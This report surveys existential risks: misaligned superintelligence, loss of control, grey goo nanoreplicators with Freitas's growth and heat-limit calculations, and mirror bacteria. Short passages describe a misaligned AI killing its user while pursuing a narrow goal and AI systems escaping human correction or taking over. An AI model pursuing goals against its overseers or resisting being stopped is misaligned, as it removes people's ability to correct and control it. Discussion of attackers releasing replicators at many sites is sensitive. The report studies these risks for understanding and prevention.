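# Superintelligent AI and runaway self-replicators as ways civilisation could end

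## What ending civilisation means, and why AI and self-replicators are feared together

An existential catastrophe is a disaster that destroys humanity's future, either because everyone dies or because the survivors can never regain what they lost. Nuclear war and asteroid impact are the familiar candidates. Some scientists and writers add two from newer technology: an artificial intelligence far more capable than people, and a machine, organism or program that copies itself faster than anyone can stop it. People who fear one often fear the other, because in both cases something small could grow until people can do nothing about it.

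### Three outcomes

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) gave an early and influential definition of an existential risk as one that threatens either to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to reduce its potential drastically and permanently. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, sorted such catastrophes by the future they lock humanity into: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a world whose civilisation survives in a terrible form. This report keeps Ord's first two types and replaces the third with a narrower one.

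Extinction means the death of every human being. A large enough asteroid could cause it. Bostrom estimated that the asteroid would have to be more than one kilometre across, and probably three to ten.

Unrecoverable collapse means that industrial civilisation is lost and the survivors never rebuild it. Suppose a war destroys the world's industry and the survivors' descendants try to start again. They fail because earlier generations have already burned the coal and oil near the surface and mined the richest ores.

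Disempowerment means that humans survive but permanently lose the ability to decide their own future. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, quoted a passage that describes one route to it. People hand more and more decisions to machines because the machines decide better, until society is too complex for humans to run and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. (The passage comes from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose crimes Joy condemned while granting that the reasoning had some merit.)

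Disempowerment overlaps with Ord's dystopia, but the two are not the same. Machines that kept everyone fed, healthy and content but made every important decision would have disempowered humanity, yet many people would hesitate to call the result worthless. An AI that killed every human would be intelligent life originating on Earth, so the first half of Bostrom's definition would not cover that case, though the second half might. Extinction, as defined here, covers it regardless of what survives. Greaves surveyed the competing definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* and conceded that the arguments for preferring one over another are often far from conclusive.

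A disaster can kill billions and still be none of the three. A pandemic that killed half of the world's eight billion people would be far deadlier than anything in recorded history, but four billion would remain, about as many as were alive in the mid-1970s. If they kept their institutions and their numbers grew by 1 per cent a year, the population would recover in about seventy years. Bostrom called risks of this sort "endurable", though he added that he did not mean acceptable. According to an EA Forum entry on the subject, a collapse counts as existential only if it is global and irreversible.

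Irreversibility is the much harder condition to establish, because nobody can watch a collapsed civilisation for ever to confirm that it never recovers. Bostrom argued that depleted mines and oilfields would make a second industrial revolution harder than the first, while surviving books and records would make it easier. He did not claim to know which effect would be stronger.

### The vocabulary of the two fears

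A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task. Misalignment is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want. In Bostrom's example of the two combined, someone asks a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The disaster results from a goal that left out nearly everything the machine's makers cared about, not from malice.

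Loss of control is a state in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. A misaligned program, which pursues the wrong goal, is a nuisance rather than a loss of control as long as somebody can turn it off. People can also be disempowered without any machine openly defying them. In the passage that Joy quoted, people come to depend on machines one decision at a time until they can no longer practically refuse what the machines decide, though they never chose to give up power and no machine seized it.

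A self-replicator is anything that makes working copies of itself from what it finds around it. Bacteria and computer worms do this, and so would a factory that mined its own ore and built more factories. None of these needs to be intelligent, and a superintelligence could be dangerous even as a single machine that never copied itself.

### Doubling, replacement and limits

Claims about runaway growth rest on simple arithmetic. If one object becomes two, two become four, and so on, then after n doublings there are 2^n objects. Growing from 1 object to N therefore takes log2 N doublings. Twenty doublings give 1,048,576 objects, and a hundred give about 10^30. A bacterium weighs roughly a trillionth of a gram, so 10^30 objects of that weight would weigh about a trillion tonnes.

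The time this takes is the number of doublings multiplied by the doubling time, the period in which the population doubles. A hundred doublings take a little over four days if the doubling time is one hour, and a century if it is one year. Most disagreement about how fast a given replicator could spread is therefore about its doubling time. The starting population matters far less, because beginning with a thousand copies instead of one saves only about ten doublings.

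Doubling also leaves little warning. A population that has used 1 per cent of its raw material is fewer than seven doublings from using all of it, which for the hourly replicator means less than seven hours. Finding a second supply as large as the first would add only one doubling, or one hour.

Whether growth starts at all depends on the replacement number, R, which is the average number of working copies that each copy makes before something removes it. Epidemiologists use the same quantity for infections. After n generations, one copy has become R^n copies on average, so the expected number grows if R is above one and shrinks if R is below one. If R is 1.1, a thousand copies become nearly fourteen million after a hundred generations. If R is 0.9, the line has almost certainly died out by then, having produced about ten thousand copies in all, including the original thousand.

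A replicator can die out while its numbers are small even if each copy makes more than one new copy on average (an R above 1). In the simplest random model, where the number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution, a line that begins with a single copy and has an R of 1.1 dies out about 82 times in 100. Repeated releases can therefore matter more than one release, because each gives the replicator another chance to get past the early stage.

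The replacement number also determines how much defenders have to do. To stop growth, they must prevent at least 1 − 1/R of the copying that would otherwise succeed, which is half when R is 2 and nine-tenths when R is 10. They can do this without finding every copy, but they must keep preventing copying until the last one is gone.

Exponential growth always ends when a resource the replicators need becomes scarce, such as energy, a chemical element or suitable computers. Each copy then makes fewer successors, R falls to one, and the population levels off or crashes. Human survival depends on whether this happens after the replicators have filled one laboratory tank or only after they have consumed the world's plant life. Designers can also choose the limit in advance. Bostrom mentioned nanomachines that depend on a chemical not found in the wild, so that any escaped machine would run out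 of feedstock at once.

### Von Neumann's machine

In a 1948 lecture, *The general and logical theory of automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann answered the question of whether a machine could copy itself, as living things do. He imagined a reservoir with large numbers of elementary machine parts floating in it, and thought about a dozen kinds of part would be enough. He asked whether someone could assemble a device from these parts that would then build others exactly like itself.

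There is an apparent obstacle. To copy itself the machine seems to need a complete plan of itself, the plan would have to include a plan of the plan, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided the regress by dividing the work among three components and a set of instructions:

- A constructor, A, builds any machine whose description it receives.
- A copier, B, duplicates any description without interpreting it.
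- A controller, C, sets A and B to work in turn.

The constructor, copier and controller together form a machine, D, which carries a description of these three parts alone. The controller first has the constructor build a new D from the description. It then has the copier duplicate the description, places the duplicate inside the new D and releases the new machine. This machine is identical to the first, instructions included. The description does not have to describe itself, because the machine copies it as text as well as following it as instructions.

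Molecular biologists later found much the same arrangement in cells. Freitas and Merkle (2004) wrote in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that ribosomes do the constructing, the enzyme DNA polymerase does the copying, regulatory molecules act as the controller, and DNA holds the description. They added that the match is incomplete because cells are more complicated than the scheme.

According to Binghamton University's *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, von Neumann was looking for machines that could evolve, and he regarded duplication alone as trivial because crystals achieve it. If the description covers D and also some other device, F, the machine will copy itself and build F as well. A chance error in the description of F passes to every descendant without stopping reproduction. This adds to the worry about runaway replicators, because a machine that can inherit errors might also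 inherit the loss of a safety feature.

Von Neumann's argument shows little more than that self-copying machines are possible in principle. He assumed a supply of ready-made parts, and did not say where the machine would get energy, how long a copy would take, or how it might make its own components out of soil or scrap. Without those details, the proof can't be used to work out the doubling time or the limiting resource.

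### Joy's essay and a reply

Bill Joy brought the two fears together for a wide audience in an essay for *Wired*, a magazine known for its enthusiasm about the digital future. He was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology because he was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy argued that the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century needed rare materials, secret knowledge or large installations, so in practice mainly governments could build them. He expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to need none of these, so that knowledge alone would one day allow a small group, or a single person, to do enormous damage.

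Self-replication makes the damage enormous. "A bomb is blown up only once," Joy wrote, "but one bot can become many". An engineered plague spreads from person to person. Nanomachines might spread in a similar way through the whole biosphere, as the engineer Eric Drexler had warned in the 1980s. Joy included intelligent robots because he thought that once one existed, it would be a small step to a robot that could make improved copies of itself, an idea close to the "intelligence explosion" that the statistician I. J. Good had described in 1965. This step connects AI to an argument that is otherwise about copying, but it is the least developed part of the essay. Joy used forecasts of computing power to predict that hardware would be sufficient for intelligent robots by 2030, and said little about how anyone would get from fast hardware to a machine that thinks.

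Joy's remedy was relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He chose it after rejecting two alternatives. He argued that colonising space would leave most people behind and might carry the danger along, and that defensive shields would come too late or be as dangerous as what they guarded against. For example, Drexler's proposed "immune system" of protective nanomachines might attack the biosphere itself. Joy cited as precedents the United States' unilateral decision to give up its biological weapons programme and the treaties of 1972 and 1993 against biological and chemical weapons.

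Joy saw that the comparison was weak because governments had developed those weapons largely for military use, whereas companies were pursuing genetics, nanotechnology and robotics for profit, and the same laboratory could do both harmless and dangerous work. Inspectors would have to check commercial research on an unprecedented scale, which would compromise privacy and trade secrets, and scientists would have to be ready to report their colleagues. He thought the problem was difficult but solvable. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, rejected relinquishment in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* (2001) but said he shared Joy's concern about self-replicating technologies.

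John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid replied within weeks. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000), they mainly accused Joy of tunnel vision for considering technology but leaving out society. They recalled that enthusiasts in the 1950s had predicted a nuclear generator in every home, but protest, regulation, accidents and treaties then drastically slowed the spread of nuclear power. Genetically modified crops had looked unstoppable in 1999 but were meeting consumer boycotts a year later. They wrote that futurists tend to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as though every step after the first were easy. A peptide that copies itself is very far from a species of robots, and people would have many chances to intervene along the way.

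The reply is strongest for the period before anyone builds a replicator. Protesters and regulators could slow nuclear power because reactors are big, expensive and easy to find, but Joy argued that the new technologies might be none of these. A boycott would also do little about a replicator that is already loose with an R above one. *Don't Count Society Out*, a longer version of the reply (Brown and Duguid, 2001), grants that the potential for self-replication poses a profound challenge to society.

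Brown and Duguid also observed that a warning can keep its own prediction from coming true by rousing people to act. In their view, Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation, and H. G. Wells, who predicted a society crushed by its machines, both helped to prevent what they foretold. By that reasoning, Joy's essay is itself one of the social checks he overlooked. The two sides differ less in practice than their tone suggests, because both relied on collective restraint. Joy doubted that it would come in time without a deliberate agreement backed by inspections, while Brown and Duguid expected it to arise from ordinary politics and markets.

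Forecasts on both sides have held up poorly since 2000. Joy thought a breakthrough to molecular "assemblers", machines that build things atom by atom, was quite likely within twenty years, but it did not come. Brown and Duguid wrote that robots could not learn in any significant way, which held them back, and that computer science was about as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's learning or command of language. Learning from data has since become the standard way to build AI, and many systems built this way converse fluently.

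### The cases to come

Joy's three technologies have developed into more specific proposals. This report first covers grey goo, nanomachines that convert living matter into copies of themselves, and mirror bacteria, which biologists have asked one another not to build. It then covers AI programs that copy themselves across computers, takeover by a superintelligence, a scenario in which AI systems improve themselves and robots build more robots, and a gradual loss of control without any takeover. Nuclear winter, pandemics and social collapse are included for comparison. For each case, the report covers what starts it, how it grows, what limits it, and whether anyone is left to recover.

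## Grey goo: self-copying nanomachines that consume living matter

Each grey goo machine would be smaller than most bacteria and would use plants, animals and people as a source of carbon and energy. If the machines consumed the whole biosphere, humanity would go extinct.

Drexler described the danger in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). He proposed molecular assemblers, devices too small to see that would build products, including more assemblers, by guiding molecules into place. He imagined artificial "plants", with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the day, that could outcompete real plants and crowd the biosphere with inedible foliage. He also imagined tough, omnivorous "bacteria" that could spread like pollen, copy themselves swiftly and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He wrote that people already had trouble controlling viruses and fruit flies,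 and that without preparation they might be unable to stop such replicators.

The machines need not be grey or gooey. Drexler said the name emphasised that replicators able to wipe out life might be less inspiring than a single species of crabgrass. He thought a simple laboratory accident could release them.

Robert Freitas, then a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, quoted this warning and tried to quantify it in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). He cited Joy's essay as one of the discussions that made the work necessary. He called the process "global ecophagy", meaning the eating of the environment.

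### Two hours without limits

Freitas first worked out how fast replicators could consume the biosphere if nothing slowed them down. He needed a starting mass, a final mass and a replication time.

For the starting mass he used about the simplest machine he thought plausible, with two of Drexler's molecular arms, a tiny computer and about 70 million atoms, weighing about 1.7 × 10^-18 kg in total. For the final mass he used the carbon in all living things, about 1.1 × 10^15 kg, because the machines would consist mostly of carbon. Life is roughly 23 per cent carbon by weight, so the whole biosphere weighs about 5 × 10^15 kg, and he assumed that at most 23 per cent of that weight could end up as machines.

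The replication time depends on how fast the arms work. Each could put about a million molecules in place every second, so two arms would need at least 35 seconds to handle 70 million atoms one at a time. Freitas considered 100 seconds a reasonable minimum. The fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes to replicate, and they can digest only a few kinds of food.

He also assumed that each new component starts work as soon as it is ready, before the rest of the copy exists. Growth is then continuous, and the time needed is

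t = τ × ln(final mass / starting mass),

where τ is the replication time. The final mass is about 7 × 10^32 times the starting mass, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 76. With τ at 100 seconds the conversion takes 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours. The 76 counts multiplications by e (about 2.718), which correspond to about 109 doublings. If a copy could do nothing until it was complete, 109 doublings at 100 seconds each would take about three hours.

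This calculation gives a time shorter than Drexler's "matter of days", but it assumes that every machine always has food, fuel and somewhere to put its waste heat.

Freitas argued that ordinary rock would supply too little fuel. Natural radioactivity provides less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre of rock, but nanomachine designs need at least a hundred thousand watts per cubic metre. Living matter contains both carbon and fuel. The vegetation on a typical square metre of land holds about 10^8 joules, ten times the energy visible sunlight could deliver to it in a cloudless working day.

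### Wind and sulphur

How quickly replicators could spread around the world depends on how many places they are released from. Freitas assumed that they would drift on the wind at about 10 metres per second. From a single release site, as in an accident, they would take at least three weeks to travel halfway round the world at that speed, and Freitas estimated about 30 days. Someone who released them on purpose could avoid most of this delay by using many sites. With 10,000 evenly spaced sites the spread would take six hours, and with a million it would take 40 minutes.

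Some elements would also run short. Published designs for nanomachine parts contain 3.7 to 8 per cent sulphur by weight, but the human body, which Freitas used to represent living matter, contains only about 0.2 per cent. A replicator might have to process up to 41 times its own weight of living matter to collect enough. He treated this as a delay that would stretch the two hours to about three and a half days.

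Sulphur could also limit the total mass of the machines. If the biosphere contains the same proportion of sulphur as the human body, it holds enough for only about a quarter of the final mass Freitas calculated, even with the design that needs the least sulphur. The machines would have to get the rest from soil and rock, where sulphur is scarcer still. Phosphorus, nitrogen and fluorine might also run short, though Freitas thought designers could probably reduce those shortages by changing the machines' composition.

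### Waste heat

Freitas thought waste heat set a tighter limit on the replicators' speed. Building the machines releases heat, which the planet can lose only by radiating it into space. Replicators that worked too fast would overheat the living matter they feed on.

In Freitas's model, sunlight delivers 1.75 × 10^17 watts to the Earth's surface. The surface radiates about 2.8 × 10^7 × T^4 watts, where T is its mean temperature in kelvins. The two balance at about 281 K, or 8°C. The real Earth is warmer because greenhouse gases trap heat, an effect Freitas left out. At 300 K, or 27°C, the surface radiates about 2.3 × 10^17 watts. The difference, roughly 5 × 10^16 watts, is the most heat the replicators could release without pushing the temperature above 300 K. By Freitas's figures, that is about 5,000 times the power humanity generates.

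Drexler had estimated that this kind of chemistry gives off about 100 megajoules (MJ) of heat for each kilogram of product if nobody designs it to save energy. With that much heat per kilogram, the replicators can build at most about 5 × 10^8 kg of new machinery per second. Machines that copy their own weight every 100 seconds reach this rate when their total mass is about 5 × 10^10 kg, which is only 0.001 per cent of the world's biomass. Starting from one machine, they would reach that mass in less than two hours if nothing restricted their growth.

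After that the total rate of building can't rise, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. About 17 doublings remain. The last takes 10^7 seconds, or nearly four months. The earlier ones take a half, a quarter, an eighth of that and so on, which adds up to about another 10^7 seconds. The whole phase therefore lasts about 2 × 10^7 seconds, which Freitas gave as about seven months.

These times depend heavily on how much heat the machines give off and how hot the planet becomes. The table converts some of Freitas's figures for the last doubling into everyday units. The whole heat-limited phase lasts about twice as long as that doubling.

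| Mean surface temperature | 100 MJ per kg | 10 MJ per kg | 0.1 MJ per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285 K (12°C) | 19 months | 8 weeks | 14 hours |
| 300 K (27°C) | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 373 K (100°C) | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

In his abstract, Freitas estimates that replicators adding only about 4°C to global warming, which he considered close to the level climatologists would detect immediately, would need about 20 months "to run to completion". But 20 months matches his figure for the last doubling alone at 285 K. By his own rule, the whole heat-limited phase would last about twice as long, or roughly 38 months. His figure of seven months at 300 K does cover the whole phase, so the two published figures cover different periods.

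The oceans' capacity to absorb heat does not remove the limit, because nearly all living matter is on land, insulated by the still air around it. Freitas calculated that burning the entire biosphere would release about 10^23 joules, which would warm the oceans by only about a hundredth of a degree if the heat spread evenly. If the same heat stayed in the machines and their food, it would raise the temperature there by about 5,000 degrees. Water would boil and wood would catch fire long before it got that hot.

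The 10^23 joules is hard to reconcile with the seven months. At 100 MJ per kg, Freitas's times for the last doubling imply that the replicators release about 5 × 10^23 joules, five times as much as burning every living thing would release. Sunlight could power further building, but in this model it adds no heat beyond what the planet already absorbs. If the extra heat totals only 10^23 joules, the planet can radiate it away at 300 K in about three weeks. Seven months therefore looks about ten times too long, even for machines as wasteful as Freitas assumed.

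### How much warning people would have

Freitas found the heat limit reassuring because fast replicators would give off enough heat to be detected, while slower ones would leave time to respond. Very slow ones might not outpace natural regrowth, which he estimated could replace between 0.4 and 10 per cent of the world's biomass each year. He concluded that in every scenario he examined, vigilant monitoring appeared able to detect the replicators early enough to deploy effective defences.

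The programmer Hal Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, praised the calculations but not the conclusion. He pointed out that the 20-month case makes sense only if the replicators must go undetected until they have finished. People would notice the loss of New York regardless of the global temperature. Once the replicators no longer had to avoid detection, they could run hotter and finish sooner.

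Finney also questioned the figure of 100 MJ per kg. Plants use about 38 MJ for each kilogram of carbon they fix, and Drexler thought 0.1 MJ per kg possible in theory. At 10 MJ per kg, modestly better than plants, the seven months would shrink to about three weeks. Freitas had argued that early designs would waste energy, especially if they had to digest every kind of living tissue, and that chemists were unlikely to do much better than enzymes soon. That is a fair point about the first replicators, but it doesn't rule out more efficient ones later.

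The investor Peter McCluskey raised a different problem in *New paper on Grey Goo problem* (2000), which is that a replicator can kill living matter without converting it. In his example, the machines turn a tenth of the local biomass into copies, cut up the rest and store it in a "stomach" for later. Most of the heat would come after everything was dead, so the destruction could spread about ten times faster than Freitas's limit suggests. McCluskey argued that the limit should depend on the least energy needed to disable living things, including the energy to build the machines that do it.

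If Finney's and McCluskey's corrections both hold, the seven months shrinks to about two days. Wind rather than heat would then limit the speed of an accidental release from one place, because the wind would still take weeks to carry the machines around the world. If an attacker released them at thousands of sites, neither heat nor wind would slow them for long.

Freitas made a better case for detecting replicators by local heat than by global warming. He wanted satellites to watch the Earth's surface continuously in infrared for hot spots. At 100 MJ per kg, one tonne of replicators doubling its weight at full speed would give off about a gigawatt, as much as a large power station. That should be conspicuous in a forest. But if growth were unrestricted, the same tonne would reach 5 × 10^10 kg in about half an hour, so defenders would need to have a response ready beforehand.

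Freitas proposed preparing for this by building defensive nanorobots and putting them in place in advance. They would not copy themselves, so they could not multiply out of control too. He thought the defenders would have three advantages: they could be built beforehand in overwhelming numbers, they could concentrate on attacking while the replicators also had to feed and copy themselves, and disabling a complex machine usually takes less effort than building one.

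He gave a rule for how many defenders would be enough to hold the replicators' numbers steady. The defenders' total weight, as a fraction of the replicators' total weight, must be at least the time needed to find and destroy one replicator divided by the time a replicator takes to copy itself. If finding and destroying one takes a second and copying takes 100 seconds, defenders weighing one-hundredth as much as the replicators can bring the replacement number down to one. By the time heat begins to slow the replicators' growth, this would require 500,000 tonnes of defenders in the right places. Finding the replicators may well take longer than a second, and the weight of defenders needed rises in proportion to the time taken to find and destroy each one.

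There would be even less warning of what Freitas called grey dust, airborne machines that live on sunlight and the carbon dioxide in the air. He calculated that they would block 1 per cent of sunlight after about 1.85 days and all of it after 2 days, leaving about three and a half hours between an obvious sign and darkness. Growth would then slow as the machines shaded one another, and they would take another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air. Freitas proposed removing them with a fine net carried by defensive nanorobots. Robots released from a million launch sites, 88 kg from each, could sweep the whole atmosphere in about 24 hours.

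He also considered machines that multiply out of sight before consuming living matter. He calculated that the heat from a population feeding on methane at the seabed would become detectable when the machines weighed about 20,000 tonnes worldwide, after they had used less than a billionth of the available carbon. Machines that used rock and sunlight would need at least 2.6 years to match the weight of the biosphere. Direct sampling of soil and seabed could detect either kind earlier.

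Finney thought these defences were far more advanced than the replicators Freitas had assumed. In one version, about 10^21 microscopic robots would visit nearly every plant and animal cell on Earth once a year, looking for intruders. Building that system would require very sophisticated nanotechnology, yet the replicators it was meant to stop were less efficient than a leaf. A dangerous replicator might appear many years before the defence. McCluskey added that early detection had not stopped AIDS, wildfires or military invasions from causing great harm.

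Freitas recommended an immediate international moratorium on experiments with free-foraging artificial replicators, as well as the satellites and a long research programme on countermeasures. Of these measures, the moratorium depends least on his timings, because it would stop people from building a replicator in the first place.

Freitas thought the nearest danger was a much simpler machine that feeds on one uniform material. His main example was rubber and asphalt, because tyres could carry the machines along every road. He estimated that the world's roads held about 3 × 10^13 kg of asphalt, equal to 0.6 per cent of the biosphere's weight. Textiles and the insulation on electrical wiring could also be targets. Losing roads and wiring would not kill everyone directly, so this kind of replicator threatens collapse more than extinction. Freitas thought regular inspection and decontamination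 might prevent it.

### Whether such a machine could work

All of these calculations assume that somebody could build an assembler. Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering fullerenes, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that nobody could. He imagined a machine that builds things by holding each atom with tiny fingers. The "fat fingers" problem was that the fingers would also be made of atoms, so there would not be room for enough of them to control a reaction. The "sticky fingers" problem was that an atom would bond to the finger holding it and not come off.

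Drexler challenged Smalley in an open letter. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the four letters the two men exchanged. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers that gripped every atom. His assemblers would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms would stay in place because they were already bonded to each other. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines inside cells, build things without gripping every atom.

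Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he asked what medium it would work in. Enzymes and ribosomes work in water, so they can't make materials that are unstable in water, and living things have never made steel, aluminium or a crystal of silicon. A water-based assembler would share the weaknesses of living organisms, while a dry one would need a kind of chemistry that, in his words, "has eluded us for centuries".

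Drexler chose dry chemistry, writing that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without enzymes and that mechanical positioning would add control to the reactions they use. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together and keep them away from anything else they might react with. He expected this to work about a million times a second with very few errors if the molecules were well chosen. He cited his book *Nanosystems* (1992) in support and said its analysis had withstood a decade of scrutiny.

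Smalley was not persuaded. He wrote that pushing two molecules together usually produces some reaction, but seldom the one you want, because that requires many atoms to move along a particular path at the same time. Guiding them would take something much like an enzyme, which would need a liquid to work in. He expected purely mechanical positioning to perform only "a very, very short list" of reactions reliably.

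The disagreement is about how long that list is, and the letters don't settle it. Drexler offered theoretical calculations and comparisons with known reactions, but no working assembler. Smalley gave reasons to expect failure but didn't prove that every possible design must fail. According to the magazine The New Atlantis (2004), no one had been able to sustain a scientific case against Drexler's version of nanotechnology. Even if that was right, the lack of a successful rebuttal doesn't show that anyone knows how to build an assembler.

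A short list of workable reactions would be a bigger problem for grey goo than for a factory. A factory's owner can supply it with a few purified chemicals and design its products around the reactions that work. A replicator loose in a forest would have to break down wood, leaves, insects and fungi, and build all its own parts from the results. Freitas had also stressed this difficulty. He thought such a machine was very unlikely to arise by accident and would take a long, deliberate effort or experiments aimed at creating artificial life.

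Smalley's argument does not rule out water-based replicators, since bacteria already are such replicators. It gives reason to doubt the threat from a diamond-like machine that eats everything, but much less reason to doubt the threat from an artificial organism built from ordinary biochemistry.

Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering were studying nanotechnology at about the same time. According to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003), many participants at a workshop the two academies held thought self-replicating nanorobots were likely to be physically impossible. But remarks by the Prince of Wales had led to banner headlines about nanorobots turning the planet into grey goo, a member of the academies' working group recalled in Physics World.

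The academies' final report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (Royal Society, 2004), gave priority to a more ordinary danger, nanoparticles. It called for immediate research into how they affect health and the environment, and for regulation to control people's exposure to them. Nanoparticles can be harmful without copying themselves, and people were already making them. These priorities were sensible for 2004, though the workshop's opinion about nanorobots did not prove that they can't exist.

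### Factories instead of free-living machines

By 2004 Drexler was putting much less emphasis on runaway replicators, though he still thought them physically possible. He and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued in the paper *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that large-scale molecular manufacturing didn't need free-living replicators.

The early focus on self-replication arose because Drexler's first paper on the subject, in 1981, used a biological model, according to *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators*, issued by the Foresight Institute, which he co-founded. Cells have to carry their own instructions, find their own food and copy themselves, but the individual machines in a factory need none of these abilities.

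Drexler's later design was a nanofactory, a fixed machine in which rows of simple arms join molecules into small parts and larger arms join the small parts into bigger ones. The Institute of Physics described it in a press release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004). An arm taken out of the factory would not work on its own. The whole factory would be no more mobile than a desktop printer, and it would need a supply of purified raw materials.

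This makes an accident much less plausible. In 1986 Drexler had feared that a replicator might escape from a laboratory, but a fixed factory that can't digest leaves contains nothing dangerous that could escape. To make grey goo, somebody would have to add mobility, a digestive system for living matter and a complete set of instructions, and make it work outdoors. In June 2004 Drexler wrote in *You have been 'grey gooed'* that nobody had an incentive to do that difficult work, because systems that don't replicate are simpler and more efficient. He complained that talk of grey goo had diverted attention from more serious issues.

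Drexler's point about incentives applies to manufacturers but not to someone who wants to destroy the biosphere, and Freitas had already considered attackers who would let replicators multiply in secret before starting to kill. Phoenix said in the press release that runaway replication could come only from deliberate, difficult engineering, and called it a more distant issue. He was more worried that people would use the factories to make powerful non-replicating weapons in unprecedented quantities, which could lead to an arms race or war.

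A nanofactory could also make more nanofactories. Freitas and Merkle reported that Drexler's one-kilogram desktop design could copy itself in about an hour if it could make all its own components. With enough purified feedstock and power, one factory could become more than a million in 20 hours. The first government or company to build one could arm itself very quickly, and Drexler told Smalley that in a competitive world, failing to develop the technology would amount to unilateral disarmament. But these factories can't gather materials from their surroundings, so people can stop their growth by cutting off the feedstock or power.

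## Mirror bacteria: a self-replicator that biologists asked not to build

A mirror bacterium would be a living cell whose molecules are all mirror images of the ones in nature. Nobody has made one. If one were made and escaped, it might spread through soil, water and living bodies, because many of the things that normally kill bacteria would not affect it. The main doubt about grey goo is whether a machine could copy itself out of whatever it found in a forest. Ordinary bacteria already do this, and the same chemistry should work in mirror image. Scientists are unsure how soon anyone could build the first mirror bacterium and how well it would survive among ordinary life.

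### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms that, like a pair of hands, can't be turned to match. Chemists call this property chirality, or handedness. Living things mostly use one form of each molecule. Their proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and their DNA and RNA contain right-handed sugars. Water and carbon dioxide are achiral, which means that each is identical to its mirror image.

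Handedness matters because biological molecules work by fitting together, and a right-handed glove does not fit a left hand. People can taste left-handed glucose but can't digest it, according to *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times commentary by researchers at the National University of Singapore. Drug makers already use this mismatch. Etelcalcetide, a medicine for some dialysis patients, consists almost entirely of right-handed amino acids. Such molecules last longer in the body because enzymes can't easily break them down.

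A mirror drug can't copy itself, and WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) states that mirror molecules are not a focus of concern. A whole mirror cell, however, could multiply. Someone would have to make it in a laboratory, because evolution works in small steps and can't reverse all of a cell's molecules at once.

### The warning

Building mirror bacteria was once a respectable ambition. At a 2019 workshop, scientists looking for ideas that the US National Science Foundation should fund agreed that mirror bacteria were a strong candidate. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," the synthetic biologist John Glass recalled in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*.

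Five years later Glass was one of 38 scientists who asked others not to build mirror bacteria. Their warning, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), appeared in *Science* with a technical report of about 300 pages. Most of them had at first been sceptical of the danger. Kate Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped once she understood the risks, according to The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn*. *Biological risk from the mirror world* recounts that the geneticist George Church, another signatory, had said in 2010 that mirror pathogens could not infect people.

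Church's first answer sounds reasonable, since a germ that doesn't fit our molecules should find it hard to attack us. The group's argument is that the mismatch would do more to disable the defences than the germ:

- Bacteria constantly slip into the body through small wounds and through leaks in the gut and lungs. In a healthy animal, the immune system clears them.
- Immune defences depend heavily on molecules that bind to particular shapes. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that immune cells display to one another, and did not reliably trigger antibodies.
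- A mirror bacterium that met little resistance could multiply in the tissues without any special adaptation to its host. It might therefore infect many species, including plants.
- Outside the body, the viruses that prey on bacteria could not infect it. Many predators might be unable to consume it, and most antibiotics made by rival microbes might not harm it.

Adamala and colleagues concluded that they could not rule out lethal infections in "a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans". They did not predict that everyone would die, and they gave no probability. They cited experiments showing that mirror proteins provoke few antibodies, but those experiments did not test mirror cells, so the idea that a mirror bacterium could kill its host is an inference.

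Mirror bacteria could cause an existential catastrophe because the harm would be permanent. An ordinary epidemic can end when too few susceptible people remain, but a mirror bacterium established in soil and water could keep infecting people, livestock and crops for as long as it lived there. Survivors of the first wave would have to farm and rebuild among the same bacteria, so a very deadly disease might lead to a collapse from which civilisation could not recover.

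### Food and enemies

Mirror bacteria would grow as fast as ordinary bacteria on achiral nutrients, according to a passage of the technical report quoted in IFLScience's *Synthetically made mirror bacteria could pose a huge risk to multicellular life*. They might not match the fastest bacteria, which double in 15 to 20 minutes, because those bacteria grow on food rich in left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars.

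Slow growth would not protect an infected animal for long if nothing killed the bacteria. A single cell needs about 40 doublings to become a gram of bacteria. That takes less than two days if the cells double every hour, and 40 days if they double once a day.

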